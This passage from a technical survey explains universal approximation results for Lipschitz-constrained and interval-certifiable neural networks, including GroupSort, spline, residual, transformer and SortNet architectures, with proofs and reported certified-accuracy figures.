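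FullSort's score of 1.00 does not prove that the network has learned the cone, because the task has a shortcut. The coordinates of a random point on a sphere in 512 dimensions behave much like independent draws from the same normal distribution, so sorting them gives almost the same list every time. A network with a single FullSort layer can score above 0.99 by taking the inner product of the sorted coordinates with a fixed unit vector proportional to that list. But at the point $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which is also on the sphere, this network returns about 0.13 instead of 1.

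Another experiment by Anil and colleagues shows more cleanly that training can fail to find a function the network can represent. They trained an image generator on MNIST, froze it, and used three-layer 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between its images and the real ones. Higher estimates are better here too. They enforced the 2-norm constraint in two ways. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the others can be smaller than 1. Björck orthonormalisation pushes all singular values to 1. Spectral normalisation allows every matrix that the Björck method can produce, so the spectrally normalised networks can represent at least as much. Their estimates were nevertheless much lower than those of the Björck networks, at 1.36 against 2.16 with MaxMin and 0.95 against 1.40 with ReLU. Since the activation and architecture were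 the same within each pair, the difference must come from training. Anil and colleagues observed that singular values rarely all reach 1 unless the method forces them to.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that this restriction does not reduce expressive power in the case that matters most here. If a 2-norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can set all the singular values of its weight matrices to 1 without changing the function it computes.

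The activations rank differently on ordinary digit classification than on the cones. On MNIST, networks with Björck weights and three layers of 1,024 neurons had test errors of 1.25% with MaxMin, 1.54% with ReLU and 2.06% with FullSort. FullSort did best on the cones but worst here, and Anil and colleagues remark that it is often harder to train. Under the $\infty$-norm constraint, MaxMin had no advantage in accuracy, with an error of 2.28% against 2.25% for ReLU. Yet its theoretical advantage is clearest in this norm, where MaxMin networks are universal and ReLU networks cannot even approximate $|x|$. These errors were measured on unperturbed images, however, and Anil and colleagues chose each network's Lipschitz constant from values as high as 100. With a constant that large, a ReLU network can leave some of it unused and still classify accurately.

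Among $\infty$-norm-constrained networks trained for large margins, MaxMin did have better clean accuracy than ReLU and withstood attacks better. The certified accuracies from that experiment are less dependable. The paper states that a network with Lipschitz constant $K$ is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if its margin exceeds $K\varepsilon/2$. But by the certificate formula, which has a factor of 2 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the margin has to exceed $2K\varepsilon$.

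## Which other Lipschitz architectures can approximate every Lipschitz function

The GroupSort theorem covers networks that apply their layers in sequence, have a single output, and constrain the $\infty$-norm of every weight matrix after the first. Most 1-Lipschitz networks in use fall outside this class.

Ordinary ReLU networks are enough if only the network as a whole must be 1-Lipschitz. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well on a closed and bounded set, in any $\ell_p$ norm. They interpolate finitely many values of the target with minima and maxima of linear functions, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. But computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so this existence result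 does not provide an efficient way to certify the network. It is harder to find architectures that remain universal when simple constraints on the weights guarantee the Lipschitz constant.

### The 2-norm in every layer

Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with a 2-norm constraint in every layer are universal, and the question still appears unsettled. Neumayer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no results, even partial ones, were known for norms other than the $\infty$-norm. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues say only that transferring the GroupSort theorem to the Euclidean setting is "not immediate".

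ReLU is a poor choice here whatever the norm. Neumayer and colleagues prove that under a $p$-norm constraint with any $p>1$, a ReLU network with one output has at most one linear piece on which its gradient has the maximum length of 1. It therefore cannot represent the absolute value, which has two such pieces.

Their alternative is the deep spline network, in which each neuron has its own trainable, continuous piecewise linear activation. Such networks can reproduce the effect of any other activation that acts on each neuron separately. On $n$ data points, an activation receives at most $n$ different values, so a 1-Lipschitz spline through the corresponding outputs reproduces the original network on all $n$ points. This spline may need $n-1$ linear pieces, but the main theorem reduces the number to three. Under the same weight constraints, networks with other 1-Lipschitz activations acting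 on single neurons cannot approximate a larger class of functions.

Neumayer and colleagues also show that under the 2-norm constraint, spline networks are at least as expressive as GroupSort networks. For MaxMin, an identity given by Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, makes the reason plain:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\max(x,y)\\ \min(x,y)\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}(x+y)/\sqrt2\\ |x-y|/\sqrt2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

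The matrix $M$ is orthogonal, so the 2-norm constraint allows it, and it turns $(x,y)$ into the sum and difference on the right. MaxMin therefore amounts to applying an absolute value, which is a spline with two pieces, to one of two rotated coordinates. If 2-norm MaxMin networks turn out to be universal, spline networks are too, but the converse does not follow.

Prach and Lampert found a function that separates the two. It has a single input and looks like a slanted letter N:

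$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\le-\tfrac12\\ -x & -\tfrac12\le x\le\tfrac12\\ x-1 & x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

A spline with three pieces equals this function, but no 2-norm MaxMin network computes it exactly on the whole line. Any such network can be written with absolute values as its activations, and the first one whose input is not constant acts on a neuron with value $\theta(x-x_0)$, where $\theta\ne0$. Before this activation, the hidden vectors at $x_0-t$ and $x_0+t$ are at most $2t$ apart, and the neuron's values at these points differ by $2|\theta|t$. The absolute value makes those two values equal, so the hidden vectors are then at most $2t\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ apart, and no later layer can increase the distance. But $\mathcal N(x_0+t)-\mathcal N(x_0-t)=2t-2$ for large $t$, which exceeds $2t\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ when $t$ is large enough.

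The proof needs points that are arbitrarily far apart, while universal approximation theorems concern bounded regions. On $[-3,3]$ with a fold at $x_0=\frac12$, the widest pair is $-2$ and $3$. There $\mathcal N$ changes by 3 over a distance of 5, which is consistent with the inequality for any $|\theta|\le0.8$. For bounded regions, Prach and Lampert have only an experiment, in which they trained networks with three layers of width 40 on 1,000 points from $[-3,3]$. After 1,000 epochs, the MaxMin and absolute value networks still had a high training error and a visibly wrong shape. Three layers are too few to support their conclusion that even a good approximation seems impossible, since ReLU networks under the 2-norm constraint also look incapable of approximating $|x|$ until they are very deep.

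The N-activation has slopes $1$, $-1$ and $1$ and two breakpoints that training can move. With it, 2-norm-constrained networks of width 2 represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable exactly. A function with $k$ kinks needs $k+5$ linear layers. This answers the question for N-activations in one dimension, but the result doesn't extend to images.

The extra expressive power made little difference on real data. Prach and Lampert compared the certified accuracy of MaxMin and N-activations at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, using three image datasets and three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer. N-activations did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but the differences ranged only from $-0.6$ to $+0.9$ percentage points. The initialization of the N-activations mattered much more. With one kind of layer on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% when they were initialized as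 MaxMin and 51.2% when they were initialized as the identity.

### Residual ReLU networks

A residual layer has the form $x+F(x)$. In general the added input makes the certificate worse, since the triangle inequality only bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by $1+\mathrm{Lip}(F)$. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* studies a layer for which the bound is 1:

$$\Phi(x)=x-\tau W^\top R(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

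The term $W^\top R(Wx+b)$ is the gradient of a convex function, namely half the sum of the squared ReLU outputs, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. To see that it never increases distances, take two inputs $x$ and $y$. Each ReLU output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input, so for some diagonal matrix $D$ with entries between 0 and 1,

$$\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)=(I-\tau W^\top DW)(x-y).$$

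The eigenvalues of $W^\top DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets lie between $-1$ and $1$. Because that matrix is symmetric, it cannot increase the length of any vector.

With a single input, $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer computes $x-2R(x)=-|x|$, so one ReLU is enough for the function that plain ReLU networks fail on. In a plain network, a neuron that switches off has slope 0 and blocks the gradient. Here, the residual path keeps the slope at 1 when the neuron is off, and the slope is $1-2=-1$ when it is on, so the gradient has norm 1 in both cases.

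With two inputs and $W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,1)$, the same step gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}R(x_2-x_1)=\begin{pmatrix}\max(x_1,x_2)\\ \min(x_1,x_2)\end{pmatrix},$$

which is MaxMin. A plain ReLU network needs a product bound of 3 for this maximum because it bounds the two terms of the formula separately. The residual layer swaps the two coordinates if they are in the wrong order and otherwise leaves them alone, and neither operation changes a vector's length.

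The paper's first theorem covers networks that lift the input to a wider vector with an affine map $Q$, apply any number of gradient steps and read out the result with a unit vector. These networks can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm on a closed and bounded set. The proof uses the restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma, which requires running two networks side by side and taking their maximum. Stacking the two lifting matrices can again raise the 2-norm to $\sqrt2$. The theorem avoids this problem by leaving $Q$ unconstrained and requiring only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz.

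This weakens the result for certification, because the weights then don't guarantee the network's Lipschitz constant. Existing implementations constrain the lifting map to norm 1, but the paper notes that its theory doesn't show that these networks are universal. It suggests penalising steep slopes during training instead, which encourages a small Lipschitz constant but doesn't certify one.

The second theorem repairs this and also fixes the width. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, the hidden vector has $d+3$ entries, of which $d$ hold a copy of the input. The network computes a piecewise linear function as a maximum of minima of linear functions:

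1. It puts two linear functions of the input into the first two entries and sorts them with a gradient step.
2. It keeps the smaller value and overwrites the larger one with the next linear function, computed from the stored copy of the input.
3. When it has found the minimum of a group, it compares this with the largest minimum so far, which it keeps in the third entry.

The network computes the linear functions one at a time, so its width does not depend on how many there are. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, 3,075 neurons per layer are enough. But the depth grows with the number of linear functions, and just finding the largest of $m$ functions takes $m-1$ residual layers.

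The constraints are now all explicit, and they bound each map in a mixed norm, which is the largest of the Euclidean length of the stored input and the absolute values of the three single entries. The GroupSort theorem similarly uses Euclidean distance for the input and a maximum over neurons after that. In the proof, the residual layers only sort two entries, as MaxMin does, so universality depends on the affine maps between them, which can increase Euclidean distances. Without these maps, the class might not be universal, according to the paper. Whether residual networks with a 2-norm constraint on every part are universal remains unproven.

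### Transformers

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, which for an image usually represent small patches. For each token, called the query, an attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens, with larger weights for those that have a larger inner product with the query. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer's slope is unbounded because the layer multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input.

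A context of two one-dimensional tokens, $t$ and $-t$, is enough to show the problem. With all weight matrices equal to 1, attention maps a query $q$ to

$$\frac{t\,e^{qt}-t\,e^{-qt}}{e^{qt}+e^{-qt}}=t\tanh(tq),$$

which has slope $t^2$ at $q=0$. As tokens can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant covers them all. Earlier work replaced the inner product with a squared distance, but according to Brau and colleagues the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

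*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) turns attention into a gradient step as well. The layer subtracts $\eta$ times a weighted average of the vectors $Ay$ from the query $x$, where $y$ runs over the tokens and the weights are proportional to $e^{\langle x,Ay\rangle}$. This average is the gradient of a convex function because the weights and the averaged vectors use the same matrix $A$. The layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query if $\eta\le2/\sup_y\|Ay\|_2^2$. In the example above, it computes $q-\eta t\tanh(tq)$. The slope at $q=0$ is $1-\eta t^2$, which is between $-1$ and $1$ for $\eta\le2/t^2$.

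Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a probability distribution over tokens, so the number of tokens doesn't matter, and measure changes to it with the Wasserstein distance. They prove that, on a bounded region, transformers of this kind can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen $C>0$. The transformers have the same two Lipschitz constants as the functions they approximate. The proof extends the Stone–Weierstrass argument to functions of two variables. The difficult step is again running two networks side by side, and they need two attention layers in succession to imitate two in parallel.

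As in the first residual theorem, the lifting map is unconstrained, and the class contains only networks that satisfy the Lipschitz conditions as a whole. Here the output map is also unconstrained. Furuya and colleagues warn that the permitted step size of an attention layer depends on the largest $\|Ay\|_2$ that can occur at that layer, which may be hard to estimate or certify in practice. An attacker who alters an image can also change every token, so a certificate would have to account for the context as well as the query. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

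### Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

The GroupSort theorem already uses the right norm in every layer for $\ell_\infty$ certificates. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study networks without sorting. They call a Lipschitz network standard if its affine layers have $\infty$-norm at most 1 and its activations are 1-Lipschitz and act on each neuron separately. The activations may be ReLUs, absolute values or any 1-Lipschitz splines.

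The test cases are Boolean functions, which map a vector of $d$ zeros and ones to 0 or 1. Any two different input vectors are at $\ell_\infty$ distance 1, so a 1-Lipschitz nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a certified radius of $\frac12$ on every dataset labelled by a Boolean function. A Boolean function is symmetric if it depends only on the number of ones in its input, as OR and AND do. For every symmetric function that isn't constant, there is a dataset labelled by that function on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies a radius larger than $\frac1{2d}$.

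The second impossibility result concerns order statistics, such as the largest or the third-largest of $d$ numbers. These functions are 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but every standard Lipschitz network, whatever its size, approximates each of them with an error of at least $\frac12-\frac1{2d}$ somewhere on $[0,1]^d$. When $d$ is large, such a network can therefore do little better than one that always outputs $\frac12$, whose error is at most $\frac12$.

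For OR and the maximum, the case $d=2$ takes only a short calculation. For any neuron $h$, add up the changes in its value when one of the two inputs switches from 0 to 1:

$$S(h)=|h(1,0)-h(0,0)|+|h(0,1)-h(0,0)|.$$

A neuron in the first layer computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ before its activation, so at that point $S=|w_1|+|w_2|\le1$. The activation cannot increase either of the two changes that make up $S$. A neuron in a later layer combines earlier neurons with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so its $S$ is at most the largest $S$ among those neurons. Hence $S(h)\le1$ for a network $h$ of any depth. The maximum has $S=2$, and a network within $\varepsilon$ of it must have $S(h)\ge2(1-2\varepsilon)$. Since $S(h)\le1$, this gives $\varepsilon\ge\frac14$.

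Suppose a network has one score for each value of OR and classifies $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correctly with margin $m$. Changing either input from 0 to 1 must move the difference between the scores from $-m$ or below to $m$ or above. These two changes add up to at least $4m$, but the two scores together can contribute at most 2. So $m\le\frac12$, and by the certificate formula the radius is at most $\frac14$, half the nearest-neighbour classifier's radius. With $d$ inputs, the sum has $d$ terms, and the same steps give $\frac1{2d}$ for OR and $\frac12-\frac1{2d}$ for the maximum.

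A single MaxMin layer avoids the limit because its first output is the maximum, with $S=2$. A weighted sum must divide its sensitivity among its inputs, but a maximum can change by the full amount whichever input rises. Standard Lipschitz networks with absolute values still fail even though the absolute value also preserves the gradient norm, so preserving that norm is not enough to avoid the limit.

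Zhang and colleagues write that they have settled the open problem about spline networks in more than one dimension, with a negative answer. Their proof covers only the $\infty$-norm. Under the 2-norm, absolute value networks can represent the maximum exactly, since

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\frac1{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}+\frac1{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2},$$

and both the inner and the outer weights satisfy the constraint. The example that rules out universality in one norm is therefore harmless in the other.

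MaxMin networks are universal in the $\infty$-norm only if their depth can grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that with $M\le\log_2d$ layers, the error on any order statistic is at least $\frac12-\frac{2^{M-2}}{d}$ at some point, however wide the network is. They report that earlier studies used MaxMin networks with at most four layers. On MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a four-layer network must miss the brightest pixel's value by at least 0.49 on some input. Representing every Boolean function takes a depth proportional to $d$, because on Boolean inputs a shallow MaxMin network can compute no more than a shallow circuit of two-input gates, and there are more Boolean functions than such circuits.

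The $\ell_\infty$-distance network, which Zhang and others had introduced earlier, needs far less depth. Each neuron computes $\|x-w\|_\infty+b$, the distance from its input to a stored point plus a bias. Setting every coordinate of $w$ to $-c$ and $b$ to $-c$, for a large enough $c$, turns this into

$$\max_i|x_i+c|-c=\max_i x_i.$$

Such a neuron can act as an OR gate on any number of inputs, and two layers of them can compute every Boolean function and every order statistic on a bounded region.

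SortNet combines this design with GroupSort. Each neuron adds its own biases to its inputs, applies an activation, sorts all the results and takes a weighted sum with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Sorting thousands of values for every neuron is slow, so the practical version fixes the weight of the $i$-th largest value at $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Training can then avoid the sort by dropping each value with probability $\rho$ and taking the largest that remains. The $i$-th largest value is selected exactly when it stays and the $i-1$ larger ones are dropped, which has probability $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$. If the values are non-negative, the average result equals the weighted sum. With $\rho=0$ and absolute values as activations, the practical version is an $\ell_\infty$-distance network, so it remains universal.

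On MNIST at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 93.40%, while GroupSort's was trivial. Zhang and colleagues attribute GroupSort's failure to the limited expressive power of shallow MaxMin networks. Their depth theorem supports this, but it concerns specific functions that digit classification may not require. SortNet also did better than $\ell_\infty$-distance networks on every dataset, although both are universal. It outperformed interval-trained networks on CIFAR-10, but not at the smaller radius of 2/255, where its certified accuracy of 56.94% was well below AD-CERT's.

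### Networks with several outputs

Most of these theorems concern a single output, but an image classifier computes one score per class. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm this makes no difference, because Anil and colleagues' theorem extends to several outputs one component at a time. In the Euclidean norm, ten scores that are each 1-Lipschitz can together have a Lipschitz constant of up to $\sqrt{10}$. Approximating a 1-Lipschitz function one component at a time may therefore give a network that is close to the target but not 1-Lipschitz.

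*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* extends its result to vector-valued targets, but with this same drawback. Furuya and colleagues attribute the obstacle to the proof method, the Stone–Weierstrass argument, which builds its approximation from maxima and minima. These require an order, and vectors do not have a natural one. Brau and colleagues list the general case as unknown.

A classifier can still do without the vector-valued theorem if each score has its own network. Suppose the inputs of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, and give class $i$ the score

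$$F_i(x)=-\operatorname{dist}(x,A_i),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of inputs that belong to the class. Each score is 1-Lipschitz. At an input of class $y$, the right score is 0 and all the others are at most $-2r$, so the lead is at least $2r$. The difference of two 1-Lipschitz scores is at most 2-Lipschitz, so the prediction is robust at every radius below $r$. If two classes are exactly $2r$ apart, no classifier can guarantee correct predictions beyond $r$ on all of these inputs.

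For each class score, the single-output theorems provide a network that approximates it to within $\varepsilon$. Running these networks side by side certifies every radius below $r-\varepsilon$. This works with MaxMin networks and the fixed-width residual networks because their weights guarantee each score's Lipschitz constant. It requires a separate network for each class and a margin divided by 2 instead of the usual $\sqrt2$. In practice, classifiers share almost all their layers among the classes and constrain the Lipschitz constant of the score vector as a whole. None of these theorems guarantees universality for that design in the Euclidean norm.

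## Interval-certifiable networks exist for every continuous function

Interval certificates need no norm constraints, but whether they succeed depends on the network and not only on the function it computes, as Baader and colleagues showed with their two equal networks that get different interval bounds. Another such pair shows where the looser bound can come from:

$$R\big(1-\tfrac32R(x)+\tfrac12R(x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\big(1-R(x)\big).$$

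For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the two terms in the left-hand network range over $[-\frac32,0]$ and $[0,\frac12]$. Interval analysis adds these ranges as if the terms varied independently, so the outer ReLU receives $[-\frac12,\frac32]$ and returns $[0,\frac32]$. The right-hand network has only one such term, and its outer ReLU receives exactly $[0,1]$.

Suppose an engineer needs to prove that the output stays below $\frac54$. Both networks satisfy this bound, but interval analysis can prove it for only one. If interval analysis fails on the obvious network for a function, it may work on another, and Baader and colleagues proved that every continuous function has a network on which it works.

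### The theorem

Let $\Gamma$ be a closed and bounded subset of $\mathbb R^m$, $f$ a continuous function from $\Gamma$ to $\mathbb R$, and $\delta>0$ a tolerance. Write $n^\sharp(B)$ for the interval that interval analysis returns when it passes the box $B$ through the network $n$. The theorem states that there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in $\Gamma$,

$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,]\;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(B)\;\subseteq\;[\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,],\qquad l=\min_{x\in B}f(x),\quad u=\max_{x\in B}f(x).$$

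The right inclusion limits how loose the bounds can be, and the left limits how narrow they can be. The left inclusion imposes no constraint when $u-l<2\delta$. It does not require the bounds to contain all of $[l,u]$, because $n$ only approximates $f$ and its range may be slightly smaller.

When the box is a single point $x$, $l=u=f(x)$ and interval analysis returns the exact output $n(x)$. The right-hand inclusion then becomes $|n(x)-f(x)|\le\delta$, which is the classical universal approximation theorem.

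The left-hand inclusion follows from this special case. The network's output is at most $l+\delta$ at a point of $B$ where $f$ equals $l$, and at least $u-\delta$ at a point where $f$ equals $u$. Because interval analysis is sound, $n^\sharp(B)$ contains both outputs and everything between them. A proof therefore only has to show that the bounds are not too loose.

The same network must work for every box, from single points to the whole region. The theorem covers more functions than the GroupSort theorem because the target needs no Lipschitz constant. These include $\sqrt{|x|}$, whose slope is unbounded near zero. The theorem extends to functions with several outputs by treating each output separately. It also holds for any relaxation whose bounds are always at least as tight as the interval bounds. For perturbations in other norms, Baader and colleagues suggest covering the ball around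 an input with boxes.

### Slicing the target by height

A construction has to overcome the imprecision of interval analysis, which appears even for the absolute value, $|x|=R(x)+R(-x)$. On $[-1,1]$, interval analysis of this sum gives $[0,1]+[0,1]=[0,2]$, twice as wide as the true range $[0,1]$, because the two terms reach their maxima at different inputs.

Classical constructions have the same problem on a larger scale. They divide the input region into small cells and add up bumps, each large on one cell and zero farther away. Ten overlapping bumps of height 1 can add up to the constant function 1, but on a box that contains all ten peaks, the interval upper bound on their sum is 10.

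Baader and colleagues cut the function horizontally instead. Let $\xi_0$ be the minimum of $f$ on the whole region, $h$ the height of a slice and $\xi_k=\xi_0+kh$ the boundaries between slices. Slice $k$ is the part of $f$ between $\xi_k$ and $\xi_{k+1}$:

$$f_k(x)=\begin{cases}0 & f(x)\le\xi_k\\ f(x)-\xi_k & \xi_k<f(x)<\xi_{k+1}\\ h & f(x)\ge\xi_{k+1},\end{cases}\qquad f=\xi_0+\sum_k f_k.$$

On any box, every slice reaches its minimum and maximum wherever $f$ does. Adding the ranges of the slices therefore gives exactly the range of $f$, so the sum adds no imprecision. The network must still compute each slice in a way that interval analysis can bound well.

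For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ this is simple. Take $N$ slices of height $h=1/N$ and let

$$s_k(x)=h-R\big(h-R(x-kh)\big),$$

which is the part of $x$ between $kh$ and $(k+1)h$. The corresponding slice of $|x|$ is $s_k(x)+s_k(-x)$. Now cap this sum at $h$. The cap never changes the value, because at most one of the two terms is nonzero, but it does improve the bounds. On $[-1,1]$ each term ranges over $[0,h]$, their sum gets the bounds $[0,2h]$, and the cap reduces these to $[0,h]$. Adding the $N$ slices gives $[0,1]$, the true range.

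On a smaller box such as $[-a,a]$, the slices entirely below $a$ are again exact and those above it are zero. Only the slice containing $a$ can be too large, by at most $h/2$. This ReLU network computes $|x|$ exactly, and its interval bounds are within $1/(2N)$ of the true range on every box in $[-1,1]$. By contrast, ReLU networks whose layers all have $\infty$-norm at most 1 cannot approximate $|x|$ with error below $\frac14$.

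### Building each slice from bumps

In general, the set where $f$ is high can have any shape, so the construction needs bumps after all. It uses them only within a slice, where a cap can remove the excess. Baader and colleagues choose the slice height $h=\delta/2$ and replace each slice $f_k$ by $h\,n_k$, where $n_k$ is a ReLU network whose interval bounds always lie in $[0,1]$. The complete network is

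$$n(x)=\xi_0+h\sum_k n_k(x).$$

Interval analysis of each $n_k$ must return exactly $[1,1]$ on any box where $f\ge\xi_{k+2}$ and exactly $[0,0]$ on any box where $f\le\xi_{k-1}$. On all other boxes, any bounds within $[0,1]$ are allowed. These conditions leave a gap of one slice height above and below the slice, so the bumps have room to fall from 1 to 0.

The bumps stand on a grid with spacing $1/M$. A continuous function on a closed and bounded region is uniformly continuous, so with a fine enough grid, $f$ changes by at most $h$ between any two points within $\ell_\infty$ distance $1/M$. For a rectangle $c$ on this grid with sides $[p_i,q_i]$, the bump is

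$$\varphi_c(x)=R\Big(\min_{i}\big\{\kappa\big(M\ell(x_i-p_i)+1\big),\;\kappa\big(M\ell(q_i-x_i)+1\big)\big\}\Big),\qquad \kappa(t)=1-R(1-t)=\min(t,1).$$

The bump contains two terms per coordinate, one for each side of the rectangle. Every term is 1 inside the rectangle. Outside it, at least one term falls steeply enough that the bump reaches zero before the next grid line.

The factor $\ell$ controls the steepness, and its size follows from how ReLU networks compute a minimum. Baader and colleagues use

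$$\min(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(R(x+y)-R(-x-y)-R(x-y)-R(y-x)\big),$$

in which the first two terms add up to $x+y$ and the last two subtract $|x-y|$. Interval analysis does not bound this formula exactly. If $x$ is at most $b$ and $y$ is at most $d$, the upper bound it returns for the minimum can be as high as the average $(b+d)/2$. So when one term of the bump is far below 1 and the others may equal 1, each comparison can halve the distance between that term's upper bound and 1.

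Comparing $2m$ terms in pairs takes $\lceil\log_2 2m\rceil$ rounds, so Baader and colleagues set $\ell=2^{\lceil\log_2 2m\rceil+1}$. Beyond the next grid line, the falling term is at most $1-\ell$. This is far enough below 1 that its upper bound is still negative after all the halvings, and the outer ReLU then outputs exactly zero. With one input, for example, $\ell=4$, the falling term is at most $-3$, and one comparison raises its upper bound to at most $-1$.

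For CIFAR-10 images $m=3{,}072$, so $\ell=16{,}384$. Even if the target is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the grid spacing equals the slice height $h$, a slice falls by $h$ over a distance of at most $h/16{,}384$. The network then has slopes of 16,384 or more, so a Lipschitz certificate for it would be almost useless. Interval certificates are unaffected, because the steep parts lie between slices that the bounds already account for.

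To assemble $n_k$, consider every box on which $f\ge\xi_{k+2}$ and take the smallest grid rectangle that contains it. There are only finitely many such rectangles. Add up their bumps and cap the sum at 1:

$$n_k(x)=\kappa\Big(\sum_{c\in\Delta_k}\varphi_c(x)\Big),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the set of these rectangles.

If $f\ge\xi_{k+2}$ on a box, one of the rectangles contains the whole box and its bump has the bounds $[1,1]$. The other bumps can only add to this, and the cap brings the result back to $[1,1]$. The construction needs a bump for every suitable rectangle, not just every grid cell, because a box that covers two neighbouring cells lies in neither of them. With bumps only for grid cells, interval analysis would give each of the two cells' bumps the bounds $[0,1]$, and their sum would have a lower bound of 0.

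If $f\le\xi_{k-1}$ on the box, we need to show that interval analysis returns zero for every bump. Every point of a rectangle in $\Delta_k$ is within one grid step of a point where $f\ge\xi_{k+2}$, so $f\ge\xi_{k+1}$ on the rectangle. Out to the next grid lines, $f$ is still at least $\xi_k$, so the box cannot touch any of the enlarged rectangles. It is therefore separated from each of them along some coordinate. The bump's term for that coordinate is at most $1-\ell$ on the whole box, so interval analysis returns zero for the bump.

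### Why the errors do not add up

A network with thousands of slices could still be useless if every slice added a little slack. To see that this does not happen, suppose that on a box $B$ the lowest value $l$ of $f$ lies in slice $p$ and the highest value $u$ in slice $q$. Every slice up to $p-2$ returns exactly $[1,1]$ and every slice from $q+2$ upwards returns exactly $[0,0]$. Whatever the others return within $[0,1]$,

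$$n^\sharp(B)\subseteq[\,\xi_{p-1},\;\xi_{q+2}\,].$$

Since $l\le\xi_{p+1}$, the lower bound is at most two slice heights ($\delta$ in total) below $l$. Similarly, the upper bound is at most $\delta$ above $u$, which completes the proof for boxes $\Gamma$. A general closed and bounded $\Gamma$ fits inside a box, and $f$ extends continuously to that box by the Tietze extension theorem.

The slices strictly between $p$ and $q$ add no slack, however many there are, because $f$ passes from below them to above them on this box, so the range $[0,1]$ is correct. Only slices $p-1$ and $p$ at the bottom and $q$ and $q+1$ at the top can make the bounds too loose.

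Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with $f(x)=-x^3+3x$ on $[-2,2]$ and five slices. The range of $f$ is also $[-2,2]$, so each slice has height 0.8 and $\delta=1.6$. On the box $[-1,1]$, $f$ rises from $-2$ to $2$, and the slices behave as follows.

| Slice | Part of $f$ | $n_k$ has bumps where | Bounds on $[-1,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-2$ to $-1.2$ | $f\ge-0.4$ | $[0,1]$ |
| 1 | $-1.2$ to $-0.4$ | $f\ge0.4$ | $[0,1]$ |
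| 2 | $-0.4$ to $0.4$ | $f\ge1.2$ | $[0,1]$ |
| 3 | $0.4$ to $1.2$ | $f\ge2$ | $[0,1]$ |
| 4 | $1.2$ to $2$ | $f\ge2.8$ (nowhere) | $[0,0]$ |

The result is $-2+0.8\cdot[0,4]=[-2,\frac65]$, while the true range of $f$ is $[-2,2]$. The bounds are still valid for the network, which never exceeds $\frac65$ because the top slice has no bumps. At $x=1$, the network falls short of $f$ by 0.8. With such a large tolerance, the theorem guarantees only that the bounds contain $[-0.4,0.4]$ and lie within $[-3.6,3.6]$.

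More slices reduce the error but require a finer grid, and the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Baader and colleagues present the construction as a proof that certifiable networks exist. They leave open how large such networks must be and how hard they are to find by training.

### Other activation functions

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem beyond ReLU to a broad class of activations called squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and approaches two different finite limits as its input goes to $-\infty$ and $+\infty$, as sigmoid and tanh do, or if such a function can be built from copies of it using only the operations of a network.

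The ReLU needs this second option because it grows without limit. Wang and colleagues use the formula $t(1-t(-x))$, which for the ReLU gives

$$R\big(1-R(-x)\big)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le-1\\ 1+x & -1\le x\le0\\ 1 & x\ge0.\end{cases}$$

For positive $x$, the inner ReLU is zero and the outer one returns $R(1)=1$. Between $-1$ and $0$, the inner ReLU returns $-x$ and the outer one returns $1+x$. Below $-1$, the inner value exceeds 1, so the outer ReLU returns zero. The same formula works for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, with limits $0$ as $x\to-\infty$ and $\log(1+e)\approx1.31$ as $x\to\infty$. For ELU, which levels off at $-1$ for very negative inputs, the corresponding limits are $-1$ and $2$.

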